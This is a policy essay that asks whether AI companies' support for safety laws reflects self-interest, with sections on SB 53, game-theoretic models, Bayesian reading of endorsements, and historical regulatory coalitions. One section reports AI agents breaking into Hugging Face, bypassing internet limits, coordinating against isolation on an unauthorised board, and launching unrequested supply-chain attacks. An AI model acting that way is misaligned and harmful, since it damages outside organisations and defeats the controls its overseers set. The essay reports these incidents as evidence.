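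**Preemption.** California's SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois lets only the state regulate the subject. Both laws also let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal rule, though in California this applies only to incident reports. Morrison Foerster points out that Illinois accepts a federal system only if it also requires independent audits. Congress could therefore replace the Illinois audit with a weaker rule only by passing a law that overrides the state's.

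A single set of rules does not mainly benefit the largest companies, because a small developer with two lawyers has more trouble following several state laws than a company with two hundred. Yandle noted that environmental groups also preferred federal laws, since it was easier to lobby Congress than 50 state legislatures. The largest companies gain most from preemption if it replaces strict state rules with weak federal ones.

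**Protection from liability.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026, would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. Even a careless developer would have qualified if it had published a safety plan and a report on its model, had followed the plan, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

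This liability protection could be worth more than any saving on paperwork. If a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of carelessly causing $10 billion in harm, its expected liability is $10 million a year. The bill had no revenue test, so a newcomer with a frontier model could have used the protection too, but developers with the most users probably have the most liability to avoid. A developer with a similar safety plan could also have qualified by accepting the EU's safety requirements or signing a testing agreement with the federal government. Several large companies had already done one or both.

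The Illinois bill doesn't let a developer and its auditor hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses its auditor each year, so it could look for a lenient one, as it could under private governance. The bill also requires auditors to have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Few firms have that experience, and the largest developers may hire the best of them first.

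Because of the shortage of auditors, an early draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030. The delay was meant to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the audit requirement. Illinois's requirement begins in 2028, which protects the public sooner but gives auditing firms two fewer years to compete on price.

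**Open-weight models.** SB 53 does not forbid developers from releasing their models for anyone to download. The cybersecurity part of the safety plan covers only "unreleased" model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. But the law does not exempt open-weight models. A developer that has released one cannot monitor how people use it or take it back, so its plan can include fewer precautions than the plan of a company that keeps control of its model.

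Companies that adapt open-weight models could face a bigger problem. California counts someone as a frontier developer only if they themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a start-up that spends $50,000 adjusting a downloaded frontier model seems not to be covered. The Illinois definition is less clear about whether the original developer's computing counts toward the start-up's total. If it did, thousands of small companies might have to file reports on models they had only modified, and some would switch to a closed model to avoid the reporting. That would benefit OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether or not anyone intended it.

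### Rules that apply only to downstream companies

The laws above put most of their duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows mathematically why a weak rule that applies only to the specialists who adapt those models can backfire, and how the developer can profit at the specialists' expense.

The mathematical model has two players, a developer and a specialist, plus a regulator. They move in this order:

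1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds its system to a level of safety *a*.
4. The specialist raises the final product to a level *b*, or gives up, in which case neither earns anything.
5. The product earns revenue, which rises with *b*.

Each unit of safety costs more to add than the last. In the simplest version, the product earns *b*, the developer spends *a*², and the specialist spends (*b* − *a*)². If the developer and specialist split the revenue equally, the developer's profit is *b*/2 − *a*² and the specialist's is *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)².

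Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.5. The table compares this with two kinds of regulation.

| | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
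| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the developer spends nothing on safety because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 and will still make a tiny profit if it does all the safety work. The developer's profit rises by 31 per cent, the specialist loses 97 per cent of its profit, and the product is slightly less safe than before. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has a similar effect, so a minimum of 0.4 would reduce safety by a fifth. A minimum above 0.5 can't reduce safety, because it requires more than the two companies would have provided anyway.

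In the third row, both companies earn more and safety doubles. Each would have liked the other to invest more in safety, but neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so. The rule forces both to invest more. This gives a company a reason, unrelated to hurting competitors, to ask for regulation.

The results depend on the assumption that customers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but much less so for protection against biological weapons, since most of the people it protects are not customers. The basic model also has only one developer, so it cannot show whether a rule would help a large developer against a small one. It does suggest that the most profitable rule for a developer might be a weak one that applies only to its customers.

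### A slowdown as a limit on output

The last of Yandle's clues is a limit on output, such as the spotted-owl restrictions that raised Weyerhaeuser's profits. The restrictions led the company to limit logging on 320,000 acres, but they also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes that leading companies slow down together, which could work in a similar way. They would delay models they had not yet built while still selling their existing ones.

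Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year and would have to spend $4 billion to build a better model (these figures are invented). If both build one, they keep the same customers and are left with $6 billion each. If both wait, they keep $10 billion each. But if only one builds, it takes half of the other's revenue and ends up with $11 billion, while the other has $5 billion. Each therefore builds. Even if the new model were perfectly safe, an agreement to wait would make each developer $4 billion better off, and customers would lose a better product.

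One worry is that competing AI companies could use safety agreements to act as a cartel. American courts generally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal, and citing safety does not easily excuse it. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court would not accept the defence that competition itself was dangerous.

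Companies have more freedom to ask the government for a slowdown than to agree on one privately. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not stop competitors from lobbying together, even if they hope to damage a rival. A slowdown required by law would therefore carry much less antitrust risk for the companies than a private one. This fits Amodei's request for government help, but asking for a legal limit would also suit a cartel.

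Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the danger comes from the race itself, so only a common limit would reduce it. They can also argue that a cartel would have no use for the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan. The second argument is only partly convincing, because any cartel needs a way to catch members who cheat, and evaluators who check that nobody is training a forbidden model would provide one. The risk of collusion would be lower if the evaluators reported to a regulator and did not share any company's prices, customers or product plans with the others.

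The form of the limit would also affect which companies gained. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a smaller competitor's scores 50. If the law set a common ceiling of 100, the competitor could catch up and give customers a second good model to choose from. If the law instead let every company improve by 10 per cent a year, the scores after one year would be 110 and 55, and the leader would keep its advantage while the rule lasted.

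## Whether a backer's profit is evidence against a rule

Anyone who reads a safety law clause by clause can judge it without knowing who lobbied for it, but few people have time for that, and even experts must trust companies about some technical facts. Many people therefore judge a rule by its supporters. Critics who point out that a supporter stands to profit may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the profit invalidates the supporter's argument, that it makes the supporter's testimony less reliable, or that it predicts flaws in the details of the rule.

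### Arguments, testimony and details

Suppose a developer argues that AI developers should have to guard their models because nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it, criminals could use a stolen model to attack hospitals, and preventing this is worth the money. The developer may also expect the rule to hurt a rival with poor security, but the argument is still valid because its conclusion follows from its premises. A critic would have to show that a premise is false, for example because the security would cost more than the attacks.

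A backer's profit matters more when outsiders can't check its claims. If a company says that its unreleased model can break into corporate networks, legislators may have only the company's word. They have good reason to trust the claim less if the company would gain from a law based on it. Once an independent laboratory has repeated the company's test, the company's motive matters much less.

A backer's motive can also suggest where to look for flaws in a rule. The clues that Yandle listed for the Cato Institute in 1999, such as easier terms for existing producers, are all clauses that a reader can find in the text. If a model developer supports a bill, a reader might first check for protection from lawsuits and preemption of stricter laws. If an auditing firm supports it, the reader might check how often the bill requires audits and who may carry them out. What the reader finds should then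 count for more than the motive. For example, the California, New York and Illinois laws put their heaviest duties on companies with high revenue, which someone who looked only at the laws' supporters might not expect.

### How far an endorsement should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Here the evidence is a company's support for a rule, and the important question is whether companies support good rules more or less often than bad ones. Let *g* be the share of good rules that companies support and *b* the share of bad ones. Someone who starts from even odds that a rule is good should then revise the probability to:

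*g* / (*g* + *b*)

The percentages below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| How companies behave | Good rules they support | Bad rules they support | Chance that a supported rule is good | Chance that an unsupported rule is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They support both kinds equally often | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| They prefer bad rules | 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |
| Support is costly, and they give it mostly to good rules | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

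If there were 100 good rules and 100 bad ones, companies in the second row would support 30 of the good rules and 60 of the bad ones, so only 30 of the 90 supported rules would be good. In the third row, they would support 40 good rules and 10 bad ones, so 40 of the 50 supported rules would be good. The last column shows that a company's silence can also be evidence.

The effect of an endorsement also depends on how confident the reader already was. If someone has read a rule carefully and is 90 per cent sure it is good, support from companies that behave as in the second row should lower that figure only to about 82 per cent. Even that may be too large a drop, because an endorsement is a bad sign mainly when it suggests that the rule contains something for the company. A careful reader may already have found that clause and taken it into account, in which case lowering the estimate again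 would count the same flaw twice.

Adding up endorsements can cause a similar mistake. If two companies each behaved as in the second row and decided independently, support from both would reduce the chance from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and would gain from many of the same clauses, so the second endorsement is weaker evidence than the first. Support from both a frontier developer and a small open-source company would be more informative, because a clause that enriched one would often harm the other.

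Nobody knows the true percentages for AI rules. Estimating them would require a list of good and bad rules that both sides accepted, but people disagree about the rules largely because they disagree about what good regulation looks like. Andreessen would presumably choose numbers like those in the second row. Someone who thinks companies mostly fight costly but useful rules would consider their opposition a better sign than their support.

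Political pressure can make a company's support for a bill less informative. In Econlib's article on anger and voters, the economist Dwight Lee observes that companies often answer political attacks with "carefully calculated support for their attackers". When President Obama criticised the drug industry during the health-care debate, the industry defended itself calmly and gave more money to Democrats. A company in that position might endorse almost any bill likely to pass, good or bad, so its support would resemble the first row. OpenAI's endorsement of California's auditing bill on the day the governor signed it may be an example.

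### When companies fund the advocates

The calculation assumes that people can tell companies from public-interest groups. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, showed mathematically why this can be difficult. In his model, bootleggers can pay for the Baptists' lobbying as well as their own, and except under particular conditions, they do best by giving the Baptists some money. The subsidy creates what he calls a "moral smoke screen", which makes it extremely hard for researchers to separate private rent-seeking from public-interest work. He warned that existing estimates of rent-seeking might therefore be too low.

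In a simplified example, which is not Shogren's own, a rule would be worth $20 million to a company. Spending $1 million on its own lobbyists would raise the chance of passage by 3 percentage points, worth $600,000 on average. Giving the $1 million to a respected campaign group would raise the chance by 10 points, worth $2 million on average. After subtracting the $1 million spent, the company would lose an average of $400,000 by using its own lobbyists but gain $1 million by funding the group.

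The group could remain sincere after taking the company's donation, like a professor whose post a company endows. The company may even prefer that, because legislators would be more likely to trust a sincere group. The donation suggests that the company expects to benefit, but it is weak evidence that the group has changed its views. Donating would make less sense if the group wanted a rule that would hurt the company, or if the donation led other donors to withdraw. It could also backfire if the public found out.

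McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019) argue in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking* that groups "caught" seeking a policy only for private gain risk a public backlash, and that moral arguments reduce the risk. This gives a company a reason to find Baptist allies even if it could afford all the lobbying itself.

AI safety groups receive money from people with stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested, according to the company's announcement. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has made grants to the Center for AI Safety and many other groups. Anthropic itself funded Public First Action, which is an election group, not a research charity.

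These links fit Shogren's model, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Someone who has worried about AI for years might fund safety research and also invest in a company that promised to be careful. The Future of Life Institute began in 2014, seven years before Anthropic's first large round, so Anthropic cannot have created it as a front. An investor's interests can still influence which projects get funded later, even without instructions.

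Some groups have denied such links. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the youth group that supported California's SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said publicly that the communications with Musk that OpenAI asked about did not exist. He considered the subpoena an attempt to intimidate a critic. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side.

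A denial also comes from an interested party, so it helps to look at what a group has asked for. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have restrained Anthropic as well as its competitors. A group that supports rules its donors dislike gives better evidence of independence than one that always agrees with them. This evidence is imperfect because donors may accept some disagreement to protect the group's reputation.

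Disclosure can help people see through Shogren's smoke screen, as Arkansas's campaign-finance reports helped Horpedahl do in *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*. American charities generally do not have to name their donors publicly. If a safety group published its large donations and any shares the donors held in AI companies, legislators could see who was paying for its campaigns.

### Acts that cost the companies something

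A company's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are if a company without those beliefs would have acted differently. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their models after security incidents. In the most serious one, in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. In September, an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

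OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Reuters. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

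These decisions probably slowed both companies down, and OpenAI gave up early sales of a new product. But a company that cared only about money might have done the same. If its agents broke into another company again, it could face lawsuits, provoke a much stricter law or lose customers, because few businesses would want to buy a model that exceeded its instructions.

Suppose a company that sincerely feared AI had an 80 per cent chance of pausing after a public incident, and a company worried only about its reputation had a 60 per cent chance. Someone who started from even odds that a company was sincere should raise that probability only to 57 per cent after seeing it pause. A long pause before any public incident would be much better evidence, because a company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to accept it.

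Anthropic once promised something close to that. Its Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge could have been expensive because it applied regardless of what competitors did. Dropping it left Anthropic freer to continue when stopping would cost it the most.

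This weakens the case that Anthropic would sacrifice its market position for safety, but it does not prove that its warnings are insincere. As with Sacks's challenge to slow down alone, a sincere company could make the same choice as a cynical one because it fears being overtaken. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance is better evidence of principle, since it put a large contract at risk. But that dispute was about how the government used AI, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's reasons for supporting safety laws.

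The dropped pledge is more useful as an argument against relying on voluntary rules. A company can withdraw a promise when competition makes it inconvenient, but a legal duty would remain until legislators changed it. This supports a binding rule whether or not Anthropic was sincere. Neither the dropped pledge nor the pauses show that any particular bill is well written. Even a company that believes AI is dangerous may ask for a law that gives too much weight to the company's own precautions.

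### Evidence from outside the companies

Legislators would have less need to weigh companies' motives if others could show that the dangers were real. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The first public report therefore came from the victim, which had no obvious reason to advertise the power of OpenAI's models.

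METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers. Its findings are good evidence that large groups of agents can get around the limits their developers set, but not that the agents meant to hurt anyone.

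Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulations with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and The Next Web reported the results in September. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target trusts, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked GPT-6 Astra for an attack, and the targets were outside its assignment.

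A more capable model went beyond its instructions more often in that test. The figure does not measure how often the released product would attack someone, because the testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. If OpenAI alone had reported the result, a critic could have suspected the company of exaggerating. The institute does not sell AI models, although a finding of danger could help it justify a larger budget.

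Neither source is fully independent of OpenAI. The institute needed access to an unreleased model, and METR presumably depended on OpenAI's records. A company that disliked the results could be less helpful next time. A law guaranteeing access for outside testers would reduce this problem, although the testers, like auditing firms, would gain work from it.

The independent evidence also covers less than the companies' warnings. It concerns hacking and the control of agents, and neither investigation measured whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon. This evidence gives legislators a reason to consider rules on secure testing and incident reports. To justify licensing every new model, they would need further evidence that licensing would prevent such incidents and that a cheaper rule would not.

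### How the public responds to corporate support

Yandle's theory assumes that a moral ally makes it easier to win support for a commercially useful rule. An endorsement might change people's minds even if it shouldn't. No published experiments appear to test whether hearing that AI companies support a safety rule changes people's approval of it. The closest experiments concern climate policy, trade and other subjects.

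Dür (2018), in *How interest groups influence public opinion*, tested the effect of endorsements in two survey experiments. In one, about 4,000 people in Germany and Spain gave their views on the Paris climate agreement. Some first read that large companies, a national business association or the environmental group Friends of the Earth supported or opposed it. Reading about a supporter made little difference and, if anything, slightly lowered approval. But most people already liked the agreement, so approval had little room to rise.

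People who read that Friends of the Earth opposed the agreement did approve of it considerably less, probably because they did not expect an environmental group to object. The AI equivalent might be a safety group opposing a safety bill. A company asking for rules on its own products might also have surprised people in 2023, but the surprise would wear off as more companies did it.

Dür's other experiment tested arguments about a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. It varied both the argument and the group that made it, and drew 6,826 responses from Britain, France and Germany. A specific argument against the agreement, about protection for foreign investors, cut the predicted share of supporters from 40 per cent to 19 per cent. Naming the group behind an argument made no significant difference overall. Among people with very little trust in their country's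 main business association, naming that association as the source reduced support slightly.

Dür also cites an American experiment by Stephen Nicholson that more closely resembles Yandle's story. People supported an invented ballot proposal equally whether its sponsor was the tobacco industry or a public-health group.

Companies and campaigners often endorse a rule together. *Can interest groups shape public opinion?* (Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such joint endorsements persuade the public, using 9,000 people in Germany and Britain. Some saw a message from Greenpeace in favour of a climate policy, while others saw one from Greenpeace together with business groups, trade unions and other organisations, or one that named no group. Adding business and other allies did not make Greenpeace more persuasive. All the messages raised support for an electric car subsidy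 by similar amounts, and most had no clear effect on support for a carbon tax.

Coalitions may still be useful. Hartmann and colleagues point out that other studies have repeatedly linked broad coalitions with success in changing policy. Those studies did not assign coalitions at random, so popular proposals may have attracted more allies. But politicians may value a mixed coalition more than voters do, because they can learn from it which groups will defend a decision and which will pay for a campaign against it.

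People responded much more when they learned who would bear the cost. *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action* (Menon, Nissen and Osgood, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 800 read that climate rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies, some of which might close, and would do less harm to large ones. Another 800 read that the costs would fall mainly on heavy polluters, and the remaining 400 read neither message.

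The message about small companies clearly reduced support for climate regulation, compared with the message about polluters or with no message. Among people who disliked large corporations, support was 0.57 points lower on a seven-point scale for those who read about small companies than for those who read about polluters. Among people with a better opinion of corporations, the gap was 0.31 points. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant only after adjusting for other characteristics. People who read about small companies were also more likely to think that regulation would hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong.

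This message resembles critics' accusation that AI safety rules will crush start-ups while large companies cope easily. Opponents of a rule may therefore persuade more voters by making that accusation than by revealing that OpenAI supports the rule. The accusation could work even if it were false. For example, California's SB 53 spares smaller developers its most expensive duties, but voters who had heard only that large companies would cope easily would not know that.

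Attacks on a company's sincerity may do more damage to voluntary promises than to binding laws. Kolcava, a researcher at ETH Zurich, surveyed 2,112 Swiss voters and found that accusing companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental efforts, made people think self-regulation was less effective. Similar accusations against AI companies might hurt the White House accord more than they would hurt a law with penalties, because the accord depends on the companies' good faith.

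*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. As with the Paris agreement, general support may already be too high for an endorsement to raise it much. An endorsement could still affect views of a particular bill, which most voters would know much less about.

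Many people already suspect that AI policy serves large companies. In *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), conducted in December 2025 for the advocacy group Tech Oversight, 49 per cent of respondents thought Big Tech benefited most when the president made AI policies, while 7 per cent chose ordinary consumers and families and 3 per cent chose small businesses. People who already suspect this might learn nothing new from hearing that a technology company supported a rule.

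Distrust of companies could also increase support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites research on other industries that found people were more willing to regulate an industry they trusted less, and predicts the same for AI. Someone who distrusts OpenAI might therefore want a safety law, then learn that OpenAI wants it too. Whether they changed sides would probably depend on what the law required.

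An endorsement can only work if people recognise the company. In an undated Caltech survey of registered voters, 74 per cent had heard of OpenAI but only 47 per cent had heard of Anthropic. The effect may also depend on a voter's party loyalty. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in that year's Harris poll was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap in 2024. OpenAI's support might slightly help a bill with Republican voters and slightly hurt it with Democrats, so an experiment that reported only the average effect could miss both.

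## What earlier coalitions of this kind delivered

No AI safety law is old enough for anyone to measure what it achieved. Some older rules that both campaigners and companies supported have decades of results, which vary a great deal.

### Scrubbers on coal-fired power plants

In the 1970s, coal-fired power plants were the main source of sulphur dioxide in the United States. The gas causes acid rain and forms fine particles that damage the lungs. From 1971, a new plant could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units of heat in its fuel. Operators could meet that limit by burning low-sulphur coal, much of it from western states. In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that new plants also had to remove a percentage of their sulphur, however clean their coal was. In practice, they had to install scrubbers, which strip sulphur from the exhaust.

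The percentage requirement was the part of the rule that helped eastern producers of high-sulphur coal. Suppose, using invented figures, that untreated western coal releases 1 pound of sulphur dioxide and untreated eastern coal releases 6. Under the old limit, a plant could burn the western coal without a scrubber. If every plant must remove 90 per cent, emissions fall to 0.1 pounds for western coal and 0.6 for eastern. Both are now legal, so a plant in Ohio that has paid for a scrubber has little reason to pay for coal from Wyoming as well.

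In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the policy would cost the public tens of billions of dollars, and that other methods could achieve the same environmental goals for less. Brady (1982), reviewing the book, explains that they blamed Congress for choosing the means. They wanted Congress to set air quality goals and deadlines, and let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) find the best way to meet them. Washing coal before burning it could cut emissions by 20 to 40 per cent at a much lower cost than full scrubbing, but the EPA never seriously considered it.

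A current and a former EPA official disputed this in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*. Smith and Randle objected that Ackerman and Hassler, whose earlier article they were answering, had mostly attacked a 1978 proposal. The final 1979 standard let plants with low-sulphur coal remove a smaller share of the sulphur, which made a cheaper "dry" scrubber practical. Smith and Randle cited projections that this would save $34 billion in capital costs by 2000 compared with the proposal. They also expected national emissions in 1995 to be 14 per cent lower than under the 1971 standard. Both forecasts depended on dry scrubbers staying cheap.

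Exempting existing plants from a rule meant to clean the air helped keep old coal boilers in use. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that even after 30 years, exemption raised a boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points. Exempt boilers also ran more. If 97 per cent of boilers would survive each year without the exemption (an invented figure), the increase to 98.5 per cent would raise the share still running after 20 years from 54 to 74 per cent.

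In 1990, Congress instead capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, and the government gave operators tradable permits for each ton. An operator could install a scrubber, change its coal or buy permits from someone else. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25 per cent. Estimates of the cost savings over prescriptive rules range from 15 to 90 per cent. In the first phase, 52 per cent of the regulated units mainly switched to low-sulphur coal or blended it with other coal, and only about 10 per cent installed scrubbers.

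Companies also gained from this law. Free permits helped win political support, and some clauses again protected high-sulphur coal by encouraging scrubbers. But officials could give permits to favoured companies without increasing pollution, because the total number of permits stayed fixed.

Railway deregulation, rather than trading, produced about a third of the early reductions by making western coal cheaper to transport. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Over 95 per cent of the benefits came from unexpected improvements in human health, and the ecological gains that Congress had wanted were small.

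The law gave the EPA no power to lower the cap as evidence about health accumulated. The agency tried to do so under another part of the Clean Air Act, but in 2008 a court struck down its rule, and the price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 in a day. By 2012, after a replacement rule had restricted trading between states, permits sold for 56 cents.

### The ozone treaty and DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and industrial solvents. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years, then announced in 1986 that it would support international limits. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol the following year.

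In a 1997 study of DuPont's strategy, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe attributed the change largely to the company's commercial interests. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many firms could make. Substitutes would sell for much more, and DuPont had the research capacity to develop them. A treaty would also bind foreign competitors, whereas an American law would have restricted DuPont but not them, much as the turtle rules had at first restricted only American shrimpers.

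The science had also changed. In March 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether, days after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning. The company may have acted for both reasons.

The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs helped DuPont by increasing demand for substitutes, but the treaty did not specify DuPont's substitutes, so rivals won some of the new business. It limited each country's total for a group of chemicals, weighted by how much each chemical damaged ozone, and left industries to decide how to adapt. Some electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace helped a German company develop a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, which competed with the chemical industry's new coolants.

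Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls. In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Much of this success depended on later revisions. The original treaty would only have halved CFC use, but amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a phase-out. Hydrofluorocarbons, which DuPont sold as substitutes, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

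Scientists can also check compliance without relying on companies. In 2018, researchers analyzing air samples reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### Kyoto

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, meant to slow climate change, set emissions targets only for industrialised countries. In his 1999 article, Yandle predicted that it would redistribute emissions more than reduce them, since growth in developing countries would offset most of the cuts. He also described companies posing as Baptists. When American corn growers faced the loss of a subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, they used Earth Day in 1998 to promote the fuel as a remedy for global warming, and the subsidy survived. Shell left an industry group that opposed the treaty, and it talked of developing natural gas in countries with large coal reserves.

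Yandle wrote six years before the treaty took effect, so his article is evidence about motives and expectations, not results. The United States never ratified the treaty, and global emissions kept rising.

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel draws on the Kyoto debate to discuss AI policy, though he does not discuss bootleggers there. He says governments should ask whether a danger is real, how serious it is and whether a policy could reduce it at a reasonable cost. He warns against assuming that prevention is better than "resilience", meaning reliance on markets and growing wealth to cope with harm.

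These are sensible questions, but his account of how Kyoto turned out is unreliable. Citing a blog, he says the United States never joined but roughly met the target it would have had. That target was 7 per cent below 1990 emissions, and the EPA's inventory put 2012 emissions about 5 per cent above the 1990 level.

### The tobacco settlement

In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating smokers and to reduce smoking among children. Yandle and his co-authors used these lawsuits to illustrate their idea of the televangelist. In November 1998, the four largest companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising, including a ban on cartoon characters. In return, the states dropped their claims.

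The companies also gained protection from cheaper competitors. Their payments depended on how many cigarettes they sold, so they could recover the money by charging more, and the largest ones raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once. Companies outside the settlement could have undercut them, so states passed laws requiring those companies to set aside a similar amount per cigarette in case of future lawsuits. Small manufacturers that joined early owed nothing on sales up to a quota based on their past market share. New companies got no quota, which made this a grandfather clause of the kind on Yandle's list.

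Smoking still fell after the settlement. The share of high-school students who smoked dropped from 36 per cent in 1997 to 16 per cent in 2013, according to the federal government's survey. Among adults it fell from 24 per cent in 1998 to about 12 per cent in 2022. Higher prices probably helped, especially with teenagers, who have less money, but so did later taxes and bans on smoking indoors. The whole decline therefore can't be attributed to the settlement.

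The 1998 tobacco settlement set no targets for reducing youth smoking. An earlier version, which failed in Congress, would have penalised companies if youth smoking did not fall by 30 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. The settlement also let states spend the money as they liked, and most of it went to purposes other than reducing smoking. Some states borrowed against future payments, which gave them a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

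### Dodd-Frank and the largest banks

In his essay for Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen uses the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to show how bootleggers win. He says reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now "much, much larger".

According to their annual reports, the combined assets of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo grew by 52 per cent in dollars, from about $7.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $11 trillion at the end of 2022. The American economy, measured in the same way, grew by about 76 per cent over that period, so the four banks' assets fell from about 49 per cent of annual output to about 42 per cent. Asset growth varied widely among the banks, from 25 per cent at Citigroup to 69 per cent at JPMorgan.

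Size alone cannot show whether the law protected these banks from competition. In a 2015 Harvard Kennedy School paper, Marshall Lux and Robert Greene found that small community banks lost market share about twice as fast after the law passed as in the four years before. That supports Andreessen's argument, although community banks had been declining for decades. Few new banks have opened since the crisis. Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in 2016 that low interest rates and weak demand would have caused at least three-quarters of that decline without any change in regulation, so a barrier to entry could explain only the remainder.

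The act also placed its strictest requirements on large banks. It set the main threshold at $50 billion in assets, and Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018. The bootlegger in this case, Silicon Valley Bank, wanted a weaker rule. Its chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, and the bank had about $210 billion in assets when it failed in 2023.

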